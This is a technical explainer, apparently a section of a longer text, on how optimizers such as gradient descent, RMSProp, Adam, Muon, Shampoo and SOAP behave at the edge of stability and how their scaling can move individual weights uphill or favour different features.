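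Angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Sharpness is observed to stay near $2/\eta$, and this determines $\sigma^2$, because only one value cancels the increase in sharpness that ordinary descent would cause. In the valley example the formula gives 0.02. When the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, or ordinary descent would lower it, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow follows the gradient alone. If the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ in several directions together, a matrix of average squares and products replaces $\sigma^2$.

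Putting this value of $\sigma^2$ into the flow removes the part of the descent direction that would increase sharpness. The loss at the average position then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\eta\left(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 - \frac{\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle^2}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\right) \le 0$$

The loss along the central flow therefore never rises and is a Lyapunov function for the averaged path. The measured loss is higher because the actual positions are on the valley walls. With one bouncing direction, the average difference between the two losses is $\sigma^2/\eta$, or 0.2 in the example. Changes in this difference produce the short-term rises in the loss curve.

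Plain gradient descent at the edge of stability thus lowers the original loss subject to a limit on sharpness. In the example, $y$ stays near 20, although a larger $y$ would lower the valley floor. So even plain gradient descent can limit a component's growth when further growth would reduce the loss at the average position.

It can also make a component grow at an apparent cost. Suppose a third parameter $z$ makes the valley flatter but adds a cost of its own:

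$$L(x,y,z) = \tfrac12\,(y-z)\,x^2 - 0.01\,y + 0.005\,z^2$$

Without bouncing, $z$ would stay at zero. At the edge of stability, the central flow raises $z$ from 0 to 1, which allows $y$ to rise from 20 to 21. The increase in $z$ raises the loss by 0.005, but the increase in $y$ lowers it by 0.01, so the loss at the valley floor falls from −0.2 to −0.205.

As $z$ grows, the loss at the average position rises the whole way. But plain gradient descent computes slopes at the actual positions on the walls, where the slope in $z$ is negative on average until $z$ reaches 1, so it is still following the slopes it computes. If a lower learning rate stops the bouncing, $z$ shrinks. Measuring at the average position could therefore lead us to classify $z$ as harmful, even though its growth made a lower loss possible at the higher learning rate.

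### How well the averaged path predicts real training

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six kinds of network, using a subset of a standard image collection and an artificial sorting task. In the image classifier described earlier, a second direction reached the edge of stability at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters throughout and predicted how strongly they oscillated in each direction, while the path of ordinary smooth descent drifted away from them.

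The predictions became less accurate at higher learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt changes of slope. They were often more accurate for squared error than for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverged partway through, whereas the central flow never diverges.

Later work supports this picture and shows where it is approximate. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents another smooth model that lets the size of the oscillation lag behind the sharpness. In its test on an image network, both flows followed the training loss but stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. When several directions were at the edge, the actual sharpness settled somewhat above $2/\eta$. Regis and Chewi found that the tracking error of their flows grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the edge and about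 doubled when a third did. Even then, the flows were more than ten times as close to the real path as ordinary smooth descent was.

The original derivation is informal. Berthier gives it a firmer basis by treating the loss as a steep valley plus a weak slope of relative size $\varepsilon$ along its floor. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the constant in AdamW.) The bouncing happens from one step to the next, the cycles of sharpness take on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these scales are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the path of gradient descent approaches the central flow.

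Berthier's calculation is not a proof. It assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Berthier notes that artificial losses can violate this assumption and make the prediction fail.

### The step sizes that RMSProp settles on

RMSProp divides each parameter's learning rate by the square root of a running average of its squared slopes. Oscillations increase these squared slopes, which shortens the steps. At the edge of stability, RMSProp therefore limits oscillations in two ways. It moves toward flatter regions, as plain gradient descent does, and it takes shorter steps.

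Cohen and colleagues derive a central flow for this case as well. Let $p_i$ be the inverse of parameter $i$'s step size, and let $P$ be the preconditioner, the diagonal matrix containing these values. The averaged path follows

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -P^{-1}\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\nabla\langle H, \Sigma\rangle\right]$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average squares and products of the oscillations, and the second term in the bracket is a curvature penalty. If the step sizes adapt quickly enough compared with the parameters, they settle at values that solve a minimization problem:

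$$\min_{p_i > 0}\;\sum_i p_i + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\sum_i\frac{g_i^2}{p_i} \qquad\text{such that}\qquad H \preceq 2P$$

The condition on the right requires steps short enough to prevent growing oscillations. Within that limit, RMSProp's step sizes minimize the total of the two sums. The first sum favors long steps. The second is proportional to how fast the steps would lower the loss, so including it in the total slows training.

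If the curvature matrix is diagonal, the solution sets each parameter's step size to the smaller of $2/h_i$ and $\eta/|g_i|$, where $h_i$ is the parameter's curvature and $g_i$ is its slope. Suppose one parameter has a curvature of 100 and a slope of 0.1, and another has a curvature of 1 and a slope of 1. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for both, and the largest stable one is 0.02.

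| RMSProp's learning rate $\eta$ | Step size, first parameter | Step size, second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2 |

Compared with plain gradient descent, RMSProp moves the second parameter half as fast at the lowest learning rate and a hundred times as fast at the highest.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They compared how quickly the loss would fall under different step sizes at the same points in training. RMSProp's step sizes would usually lower the loss faster than plain gradient descent at its largest stable step, but there were exceptions, especially at low learning rates. Step sizes chosen with the first sum alone would lower it faster than both.

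The curvature penalty also slows progress at first but speeds it up later. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the central flow, the parameters entered sharper regions, the steps became shorter and the loss eventually fell more slowly.

### Momentum and mini-batches at the edge of stability

The first central flows did not cover momentum. In November 2026, Regis and Chewi derived versions for heavy-ball momentum, Nesterov momentum, Adam and AdamW. At $\beta = 0.9$, the sharpness limit for heavy-ball momentum is $3.8/\eta$, the same as on a simple bowl, and the limit for Nesterov momentum is about $1.36/\eta$. Adam averages past slopes instead of adding them up, so its limit is $38/\eta$, which applies to the curvature after Adam rescales each parameter.

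The flows were tested on three small image networks, with 5,000 training images and exact gradients. Adam used its common settings of 0.9 and 0.999. The rescaled sharpness in the real runs fluctuated within a few percent of the predicted limit. The networks had only about 31,000 to 157,000 parameters, so these tests provide little direct evidence about the accuracy of the flows in large language models.

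Mini-batches are a more serious complication. According to Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, fluctuations from mini-batches also push training toward lower curvature, but they start before the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$. The sharpness therefore levels off below that value. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the edge of stability disappeared from language-model training when the mini-batches were small enough. In their original paper, Cohen and colleagues left open whether mini-batch training fluctuates around any smooth, non-random path.

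### When one function keeps falling

With exact gradients, heavy-ball momentum still has a falling energy at the edge of stability. Let $m$ be the running average of past gradients, let $\eta$ be the learning rate that multiplies it, and let $F$ be the gradient plus the curvature penalty. The equations of Regis and Chewi then imply

$$E = L(\bar w) + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)}\lVert m\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\eta\beta\lVert m\rVert^2 - \eta(1-\beta)\lVert F\rVert^2 \le 0$$

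The averaged path keeps the curvature in the bouncing directions constant, so the penalty always acts at right angles to the motion. It can therefore change the parameters' direction but cannot add energy, like the wall of a track guiding a rolling ball.

The same kind of calculation for RMSProp shows where the guarantee is lost. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared oscillation of parameter $i$, the loss at the average position changes at the rate

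$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\sum_i\frac{F_i^2}{p_i} - \sum_i\frac{dp_i}{dt}\,\sigma_i^2$$

The first sum always lowers the loss. The second can raise it when the steps of oscillating parameters become longer, because $p_i$ then falls. Longer steps require lower curvature, and moving to a flatter region can raise the loss somewhat. The same would apply to plain gradient descent if someone raised its learning rate during training.

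In one limit, RMSProp again lowers a single function. With a high learning rate and a short memory for squared slopes, Cohen and colleagues reduce the central flow to descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta^2}{4}\sum_i \hat p_i(w)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the inverse step size that comes from the first sum of the minimization problem alone. Each parameter has its own step size, but all of them lower this function. It is an effective loss in the full sense, and its lowest point can differ from that of $L$, because it trades some loss for lower curvature. The limit is an idealization, since Cohen and colleagues expect the central flow to break down if the memory becomes too short.

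Outside that limit, the strength of the penalty and the step sizes can depend on the path training took, and the equations do not give a single function that falls during training. Adam adds momentum to these changing step sizes, so the energy argument for heavy-ball momentum does not apply to it.

The push on each parameter still comes from the slopes of the shared loss and from the parameter's effect on the loss's curvature. In these equations, the parameter's own history enters only through its velocity and step sizes.

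## Does Adam's per-parameter scaling change more than step sizes?

Adam's per-parameter scaling does change more than step sizes. Without momentum, it never moves an individual parameter uphill on the gradient it uses. But how much a parameter grows depends on whether its slope keeps the same sign, and hardly at all on how large the slope is. The outcome also depends on the coordinates in which the parameters are written, and networks with the same training loss can rely on different features of the data.

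### Adam line by line

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, treat each parameter separately. If $g_t$ is the parameter's slope on the current mini-batch, the optimizer first updates two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The first average is ordinary momentum. The second records how large the slopes have been, whatever their sign. The default settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

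Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. If the first slope is 2, then $m_1 = 0.2$ and $v_1 = 0.004$, although the slope is 2 and its square is 4. The next line corrects this bias:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

At step 1 the divisors are 0.1 and 0.001, which gives exactly 2 and 4. After a few thousand steps both divisors are close to 1 and the correction disappears. The last line moves the parameter:

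$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

In the example the fraction is $2/\sqrt4 = 1$, so the parameter falls by the learning rate, $\eta$. A first slope of 200 would have given the same step, because multiplying every slope by a positive constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

The constant $\varepsilon$, normally $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero and also shrinks the steps of parameters with almost no slope. A steady slope of $10^{-8}$ gives half a full step, and one of $10^{-10}$ gives about 1% of a full step.

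### Adam's relatives

Several other optimizers use parts of the same recipe.

| Optimizer | What it multiplies by the learning rate |
|---|---|
| RMSProp | Current slope ÷ root of the running average of squared slopes |
| AdaGrad | Current slope ÷ root of the sum of all squared slopes so far |
| Sign descent | Sign of the current slope |
| Lion | Sign of a blend of the current slope and a running average |
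| Adam | Running average of slopes ÷ root of the running average of squared slopes |

AdaGrad's steps shrink over time because it divides by the square root of a sum of squared slopes, which never decreases. On a constant slope, the hundredth step is a tenth as long as the first. RMSProp avoids this by using an average that gives old slopes less and less weight, but it has no bias correction. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its first step would be almost 32 times the learning rate, and Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction often made training diverge.

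Sign descent is Adam with both averaging constants set to zero. With fixed averaging constants and a very small learning rate, Adam and RMSProp follow a smooth version of sign descent, a proven result that Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida build on in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2024). The exception is when $\varepsilon$ outweighs the slopes, which makes Adam close to gradient descent with momentum. Momentum alone approaches plain gradient descent as the learning rate shrinks, so a lower learning rate can remove the effects of momentum but not those of scaling.

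### When a parameter can move uphill

RMSProp, AdaGrad and sign descent all multiply the current slope by a positive number. If that number is $1/p_i$ for parameter $i$, the parameter's loss contribution for the step, by the simple formula, is

$$g_i\,\Delta w_i = -\frac{g_i^2}{p_i} \le 0$$

Dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign, so no parameter moves uphill according to the gradient used. But that gradient comes from a mini-batch, and the earlier case with three training examples showed that sign descent can still drift the wrong way on average.

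Adam has momentum in the numerator, and there the signs can differ. Suppose a parameter's slope has been constant for thousands of steps and then becomes zero. The numerator loses a tenth of its value per step, while the denominator hardly changes. The parameter therefore travels a further

$$\eta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^k \approx 9.05\,\eta$$

or about nine more full steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common setting for large language models, it travels about twelve.

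Ordinary momentum also moves a parameter a further nine times its last step, but that step was proportional to the slope. Under Adam, the last step was a full learning rate even if the slope was tiny, so a component that barely helped the network keeps moving as far as one that helped a great deal.

The coasting still has a limit. Adam's changing step sizes rule out the exact energy argument for momentum, but they change slowly enough for a budget to survive. Write Adam's step as $\Delta w_t = -\eta\,a_t m_t$, where $a_t$ combines the denominator and the bias corrections. The definition of $m_t$ gives $g_t = (m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1})/(1-\beta_1)$, so the parameter's total loss contribution is

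$$\sum_t g_t\,\Delta w_t = -\frac{\eta}{1-\beta_1}\sum_t a_t\left(m_t^2 - \beta_1 m_t m_{t-1}\right)$$

The product $m_t m_{t-1}$ is at most half the sum of $m_t^2$ and $m_{t-1}^2$, so the total cannot be positive as long as $a_t$ grows by at most a factor of $(2-\beta_1)/\beta_1$ per step (1.22 at the default setting). The average of squared slopes can shrink by only 0.1% per step, and the bias corrections add little more than 1%, so the growth of $a_t$ stays well within this limit.

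Under Adam, a parameter also cannot raise the loss by more than it has already lowered it. This holds for a constant or falling learning rate, but only if each step's effect on the loss is calculated from the mini-batch slope at the start of that step. Noise and curvature can still make the parameter's true total effect an increase in loss, as they can with plain momentum.

Lion keeps moving in the old direction much further than Adam does, because it steps by the sign of an average, and the sign stays the same as the average shrinks toward zero. If a parameter's slope became exactly zero, Lion would keep taking full steps until a new slope outweighed what remained of the average. Suppose the slope has been −1 for a long time and then changes to +0.01. With averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.99, Lion moves the parameter uphill for about 450 full steps. Adam moves it uphill for 43 steps, which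 total less than nine times the learning rate.

### Growth that ignores the size of the slope

Suppose one parameter has a steady slope of 10 and another has a steady slope of 0.01. Gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far per step. Adam moves them equally far. What does affect the speed under Adam is how consistently the slope points the same way:

| Slope from step to step | Average movement, gradient descent | Average movement, Adam |
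|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | $10\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Always 0.01 | $0.01\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| +10 in 60% of steps, −10 in the rest, at random | $2\eta$ | $0.2\eta$ |

Under Adam, changing the unreliable parameter in the last row lowers the loss by about $0.4\eta$ per step, while changing the parameter with a slope of 0.01 lowers it by only $0.01\eta$. Yet the parameter with the 0.01 slope grows five times as fast. Kingma and Ba intended Adam to take shorter steps when slopes are unreliable. They describe $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ as a signal-to-noise ratio and argue that a step should be short when its direction is uncertain.

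Adam also makes a parameter's movement depend on its past slopes. If a slope drops from 1 to 0.01, the average of squared slopes still reflects the larger value a hundred steps later, so the parameter moves by about 1% of the learning rate per step. A parameter whose slope has always been 0.01 moves by the full learning rate.

A long period of zero slope has the opposite effect. Late in training, if a slope has been zero for thousands of steps and then takes a constant nonzero value, the first step is 3.2 times the learning rate. Step size rises to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step and takes about 2,000 steps to settle near the learning rate itself. Two components with identical slopes today can therefore grow at speeds that differ several hundredfold. The difference favors components that have just become useful over those whose usefulness has declined. It comes from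 past slopes of the shared loss, and a component's size and age give it no direct advantage.

### Downhill, but nearly sideways

Equal steps for unequal slopes turn the update away from the direction of steepest descent. For sign descent with $d$ parameters, the cosine of the angle between the two is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

The cosine between the update and the negative gradient is 1 if all slopes are the same size, and about 0.8 if they follow a bell curve centered on zero. If one slope is much larger than all the others, the cosine falls to almost $1/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 parameters that is 0.01, an angle of 89.4 degrees, so the update still points slightly downhill.

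The sideways movement has a negligible effect on the loss if the step is short enough, but it makes long steps more likely to raise the loss. Suppose one of the 10,000 parameters has a slope of 1, the other slopes are negligible, and the curvature is 1 in every direction. Moving only the parameter with slope 1 by $\eta$ changes the loss by $-\eta + \tfrac12\eta^2$, so the loss falls for any $\eta$ below 2. Sign descent moves all 10,000 parameters by $\eta$ and changes the loss by $-\eta + 5{,}000\,\eta^2$, so the loss falls only if $\eta$ is below 0.0002.

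### Why coordinates matter

Suppose the loss has a slope of 10 with respect to $a$ and 1 with respect to $b$. Sign descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both parameters by 0.1, so both move downhill.

We can also describe the same update using two directions at right angles, each of which changes both parameters. In the first, $a$ rises by 1 while $b$ falls by 2. In the second, $a$ rises by 2 and $b$ by 1. The slopes along them are $10-2 = 8$ and $20+1 = 21$. The update is +0.02 times the first direction and −0.06 times the second, so the loss contributions are +0.16 and −1.26. The positive contribution means the update moves uphill along the first direction, even though neither parameter moved uphill.

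This cannot happen under plain gradient descent, whichever perpendicular directions one chooses. The guarantee for Adam without momentum therefore covers single parameters and groups of parameters, but not every combination of them. If a feature's strength depends on a combination like the first one, scaling alone can strengthen the feature even when following the loss's slope along that combination would weaken it.

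*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this dependence on coordinates in a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each attention head's scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so rotating both matrices together leaves the network's output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that differed only by such a rotation, on the same data in the same order.

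With SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the two networks stayed together apart from rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end the products of their two matrices differed by 56%. The networks also stayed together under a version of Adam that used one shared denominator for all parameters, so the separate denominators caused the difference.

### The mark on trained transformers

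Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Because every layer does this through full matrices, rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the output essentially unchanged. In practice, a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times as large as any other, even though in theory no coordinate should be special.

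In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few extreme values dominate. They ruled out the normalization layers and found strong evidence against rounding errors. When they placed fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream, the stream's kurtosis fell to about 3 and the model performed just as well. Adam was the main remaining candidate, but they had not tested another optimizer.

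Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a 12-million-parameter model. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD plus momentum. Both runs reached the same loss, but Adam needed about a sixteenth as many steps.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in larger models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model also predicted text worst, so that comparison is weaker evidence on its own. But they also built a version of Adam that keeps its averages in rotated coordinates, and it removed the extreme values without making the model worse.

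*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) describes these coordinates as a specialized module that mostly helps to predict common words and word fragments. Models without them do equally well, so Adam seems to concentrate work that could have been spread over many coordinates in just a few.

Extreme values make it hard to store a model's numbers with few bits, a problem the training loss doesn't measure. With their rotated optimizer and a change to the attention formula, Kaul and colleagues reduced the increase in perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) caused by 4-bit storage from 3,565 to 0.3.

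*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter language model much worse after a rotation that mixed parameters from across the network. By contrast, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotation had hardly any effect on Adam's training of ResNet-50, an image network. So Adam's advantage on transformers seems to depend partly on how their parameters are laid out, though not on the particular coordinates of the residual stream.

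### Different features from the same loss

Plain gradient descent initially learns strong features faster than weak ones. Suppose a feature's effect on the output is the product $uv$ of two weights, and the loss is $\tfrac12(c-uv)^2$, where $c$ is the best strength for the feature. While the weights are small, the slope is about $-cv$ for $u$ and $-cu$ for $v$. Each weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to $c$ times the other, so both grow exponentially.

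Suppose all four weights start at 0.01, with $c = 1$ for a strong feature and $c = 0.1$ for a weak one. Under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the strong feature's weights reach 0.5 after about 400 steps, when the weak feature's weights are only 0.015. Under sign descent, all four weights grow at the same speed, so the weak feature reaches its best strength, with weights of 0.32, before the strong feature's weights reach 0.5.

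Singh compared whole solutions by using each optimizer to recover a 40 × 40 matrix, built from only three patterns, from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. Adam and the shared-denominator version both fitted the measurements almost perfectly, but the relative error on the true matrix was 0.57 for Adam and 0.20 for the shared-denominator version. Adam's solution was spread over more patterns.

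A third version kept separate scaling for each row but removed the dependence on coordinates, and its error was 0.46. About 30% of the gap therefore came from the dependence on coordinates and the rest from unequal scaling. Unequal scaling also made Adam faster, since the shared-denominator version needed about eight times as many steps.

In tests on four sets of aerial and satellite images, lowering the learning rate did not make Adam reach the same solution as gradient descent. Adam's solution remained hundreds to thousands of times further from gradient descent's than the solutions of two gradient descent runs were from each other. One would expect this if Adam approaches sign descent at small learning rates.

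Spreading growth more evenly can also help. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved for a simple two-layer network that gradient descent relies on one input feature, while Adam without momentum learns to use two and makes fewer errors. They then trained networks on data with an easy shortcut:

- **Colored patches.** Each training image showed either a 0 with a red patch or a 1 or 2 with a green patch. When the researchers swapped the colors at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.
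- **Digits and vehicles.** The label always matched a vehicle in the bottom half of the image, and matched a digit in the top half 95% of the time. On the hardest group of test images, accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. After retraining only the last layer, it was 84.7% and 71.0%. Both networks had learned a good deal about vehicles but made little use of it.
- **Logical features.** The researchers compared networks at similar training loss on a task with a complex rule and a simple shortcut. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD.

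The advantage depends on the data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel that revealed the answer to images of handwritten digits. SGD relied on the digit itself for longer than Adam or Muon did, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than theirs. As the pixel got brighter, it became the stronger feature and Muon overtook SGD. Gradient descent thus favors the strongest feature, which helps only if that feature is the right one.

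The choice of input coordinates can also reverse the result. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) showed in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that a small rotation of the data can make Adam learn a straight boundary between two classes that is further from the ideal boundary than the one gradient descent finds.

In all of these experiments, features could grow without raising the training loss. The measurements had many good solutions, and the optimizer influenced which one the network reached.

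### Which optimizers large models use

AdamW was the standard optimizer for large language models until recently, and it remains common. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, list the optimizers used to train prominent models, including the 28 that scored highest on one index of capability. Many developers do not disclose their optimizer, but all the listed models with a disclosed optimizer used Adam, AdamW or a version of Muon, which rescales whole matrices instead of single parameters. PyTorch, which makes a widely used software library, names Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant.

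Even these models usually keep AdamW for some parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training most of the network with Muon but using AdamW for the layers that turn words into numbers and back, the normalization weights, and some biases.

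## Can an optimizer that mixes gradients across parameters send some of them uphill?

Yes, it can, even without momentum, noise or long steps. In Newton's method, natural gradient descent, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, the change in one parameter depends partly on the gradients of others, so a single weight can move uphill along its own slope at every step even though the update as a whole points downhill.

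### A parameter's own slope and the slopes of others

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. With $A$ for this matrix and $g$ for the gradient, the update and its approximate effect on the loss are

$$\Delta w = -\eta A g, \qquad \Delta L \approx g^\top \Delta w = -\eta\, g^\top A g$$

A matrix is positive definite if $x^\top A x$ is positive for every list of numbers $x$ that is not all zeros. Setting $x = g$ makes $\Delta L$ negative whenever any slope is nonzero, which proves that the update points downhill. The proof does not carry over to single parameters. The loss contribution of parameter $i$ is

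$$g_i\,\Delta w_i = -\eta\Big(A_{ii}\,g_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} A_{ij}\,g_i g_j\Big)$$

The diagonal entries of a positive definite matrix are positive, so the first term can only lower the loss. Adam's denominators form a diagonal matrix, so Adam has only this term. Off-diagonal entries add the second term, which can have either sign. The total across parameters is negative, so at least one parameter must move downhill, but all the others can move uphill.

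Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian as its preconditioner. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12a^2 + 0.8ab + \tfrac12b^2$, with $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$. The slopes are +0.3 for $a$ and +0.6 for $b$, and the lowest point is at $a = b = 0$. A full Newton step goes straight there, raising $a$ by 0.5 even though its slope is positive. This change combines a decrease of 0.83 from the slope of $a$ with an increase of 1.33 from the slope of $b$. Plain gradient descent with small steps reaches the same point by a longer route, first lowering $a$ to about −0.58 and then raising it to zero.

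The guarantee fails for Newton's method where the loss curves downward, because the Hessian is not positive definite there. On the loss $-\tfrac12x^2$, a Newton step from any starting point lands on the maximum at $x=0$.

Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient descent, proposed in 1998, multiplies the gradient by $M^{-1}$, where $M$ measures how much the network's predictions change when its parameters move. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) extends the name to any symmetric positive definite $M$. The inverse of such a matrix is also positive definite, so these updates point downhill too.

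A full preconditioner has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ entries. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon avoid needing so many by mixing slopes only within each weight matrix.

### Muon by hand

Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes Muon as keeping a momentum matrix for each weight matrix and replacing that momentum matrix with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix. A square orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its inputs without changing their length.

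Leaving momentum aside, suppose the gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with nearest orthogonal matrix}\quad O \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.986 & -0.164 \\ 0.164 & 0.986 \end{pmatrix}$$

Muon subtracts $\eta O$ from the weights.

| Weight | Slope | Change | Loss contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | $-0.986\eta$ | $-2.96\eta$ |
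| Top right | 1 | $+0.164\eta$ | $+0.16\eta$ |
| Bottom left | 2 | $-0.164\eta$ | $-0.33\eta$ |
| Bottom right | 3 | $-0.986\eta$ | $-2.96\eta$ |
| Total | | | $-6.08\eta$ |

The top-right weight moves uphill. To see why, write the gradient as a sum of two patterns, using the singular value decomposition:

$$G \approx 4.54\begin{pmatrix} 0.493 & 0.418 \\ 0.582 & 0.493 \end{pmatrix} + 1.54\begin{pmatrix} 0.493 & -0.582 \\ -0.418 & 0.493 \end{pmatrix}$$

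The strengths, 4.54 and 1.54, are the singular values of $G$. In the top-right corner, the strong pattern adds 1.90 to the slope and the weak one subtracts 0.90, which leaves 1. Muon sets both strengths to 1, so the weak pattern outweighs the strong one in that corner and the entry there becomes 0.418 − 0.582 = −0.164.

Muon can also be written as a preconditioner, $(GG^\top)^{-1/2}$, which here equals

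$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.470 & -0.211 \\ -0.211 & 0.399 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-right entry of $AG$ is $0.470\times1 - 0.211\times3 = -0.163$. It is negative because the slope of 3 directly below the weight contributes more than the weight's own slope of 1.

Neither pattern moves uphill. They contribute $-4.54\eta$ and $-1.54\eta$ to the change in loss, which again add up to $-6.08\eta$. Without momentum, Adam never moves a single weight uphill but can move a combination of weights uphill. Muon can move a single weight uphill but lowers the loss along every pattern in its gradient. Every symmetric positive definite preconditioner simply rescales the gradient along some set of perpendicular directions. So whether any component moves uphill depends on whether the components are single weights or patterns across many weights.

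Muon finds the orthogonal matrix by repeated multiplication, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) describes the simplest version, which replaces a matrix $X$ with $\tfrac32X - \tfrac12XX^\top X$. This turns each singular value $s$ into $\tfrac32s - \tfrac12s^3$ and leaves the patterns unchanged. Dividing $G$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, 4.80, gives singular values of 0.947 and 0.321. Five rounds then raise the smaller one to 0.465, 0.648, 0.836, 0.962 and finally 0.998.

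*DeepSeek-V4* reports using ten rounds of a faster formula. The first eight bring the singular values near 1, and the last two settle them there. Stopping early leaves the singular values unequal, but they stay positive, so the update still points downhill.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo, an older method, keeps two matrices for each weight matrix $W$. One records how the rows of past gradients vary together and the other does the same for the columns:

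$$L_t = L_{t-1} + G_tG_t^\top, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + G_t^\top G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4}$$

Bernstein and Newhouse prove that if $L$ and $R$ contain only the current gradient, Shampoo's update is the orthogonal matrix nearest to that gradient. Shampoo without memory therefore makes the same update as Muon without momentum, so it also moves the top-right weight uphill.

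Shampoo and Muon behave differently once they use past gradients. If the gradient is the same at every step, Shampoo's hundredth step is a tenth as long as its first, as in AdaGrad, because its sums over past gradients keep growing. Muon's steps stay the same length. In practice, Shampoo users usually replace the sums with running averages.

SOAP (Vyas et al., 2024) finds the coordinates in which Shampoo's two matrices are diagonal, runs Adam in those coordinates, and converts the update back to the original weights. Without momentum, none of the rotated coordinates moves uphill, but an individual weight can. In the two-by-two example, SOAP with all averaging switched off also makes the same update as Muon.

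### The steepest direction depends on how steps are measured

Gradient descent takes the steepest direction if the size of a step is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bernstein and Newhouse show that other optimizers take the steepest direction under other measures of size. They choose the update that minimizes

$$g^\top\Delta w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2$$

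where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is any chosen measure of size (a norm) and $\lambda$ sets how strongly large steps count against the update. If size means the largest change in any parameter, the solution is sign descent. If it means the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch an input, the solution is Muon's orthogonal matrix. The name for this second measure is the spectral norm. Every such solution points downhill unless the gradient is zero.

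The two-by-two example shows how much the choice matters. Each row of this table scales the three updates to size 1 by one measure and gives the fall in loss predicted from the slopes:

| Measure of size | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | **4.80** | 4.50 | 4.30 |
| Largest change in any weight | 7.67 | **9.00** | 6.17 |
| Largest stretch of an input | 5.06 | 4.50 | **6.08** |

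Each optimizer does best by its own measure.

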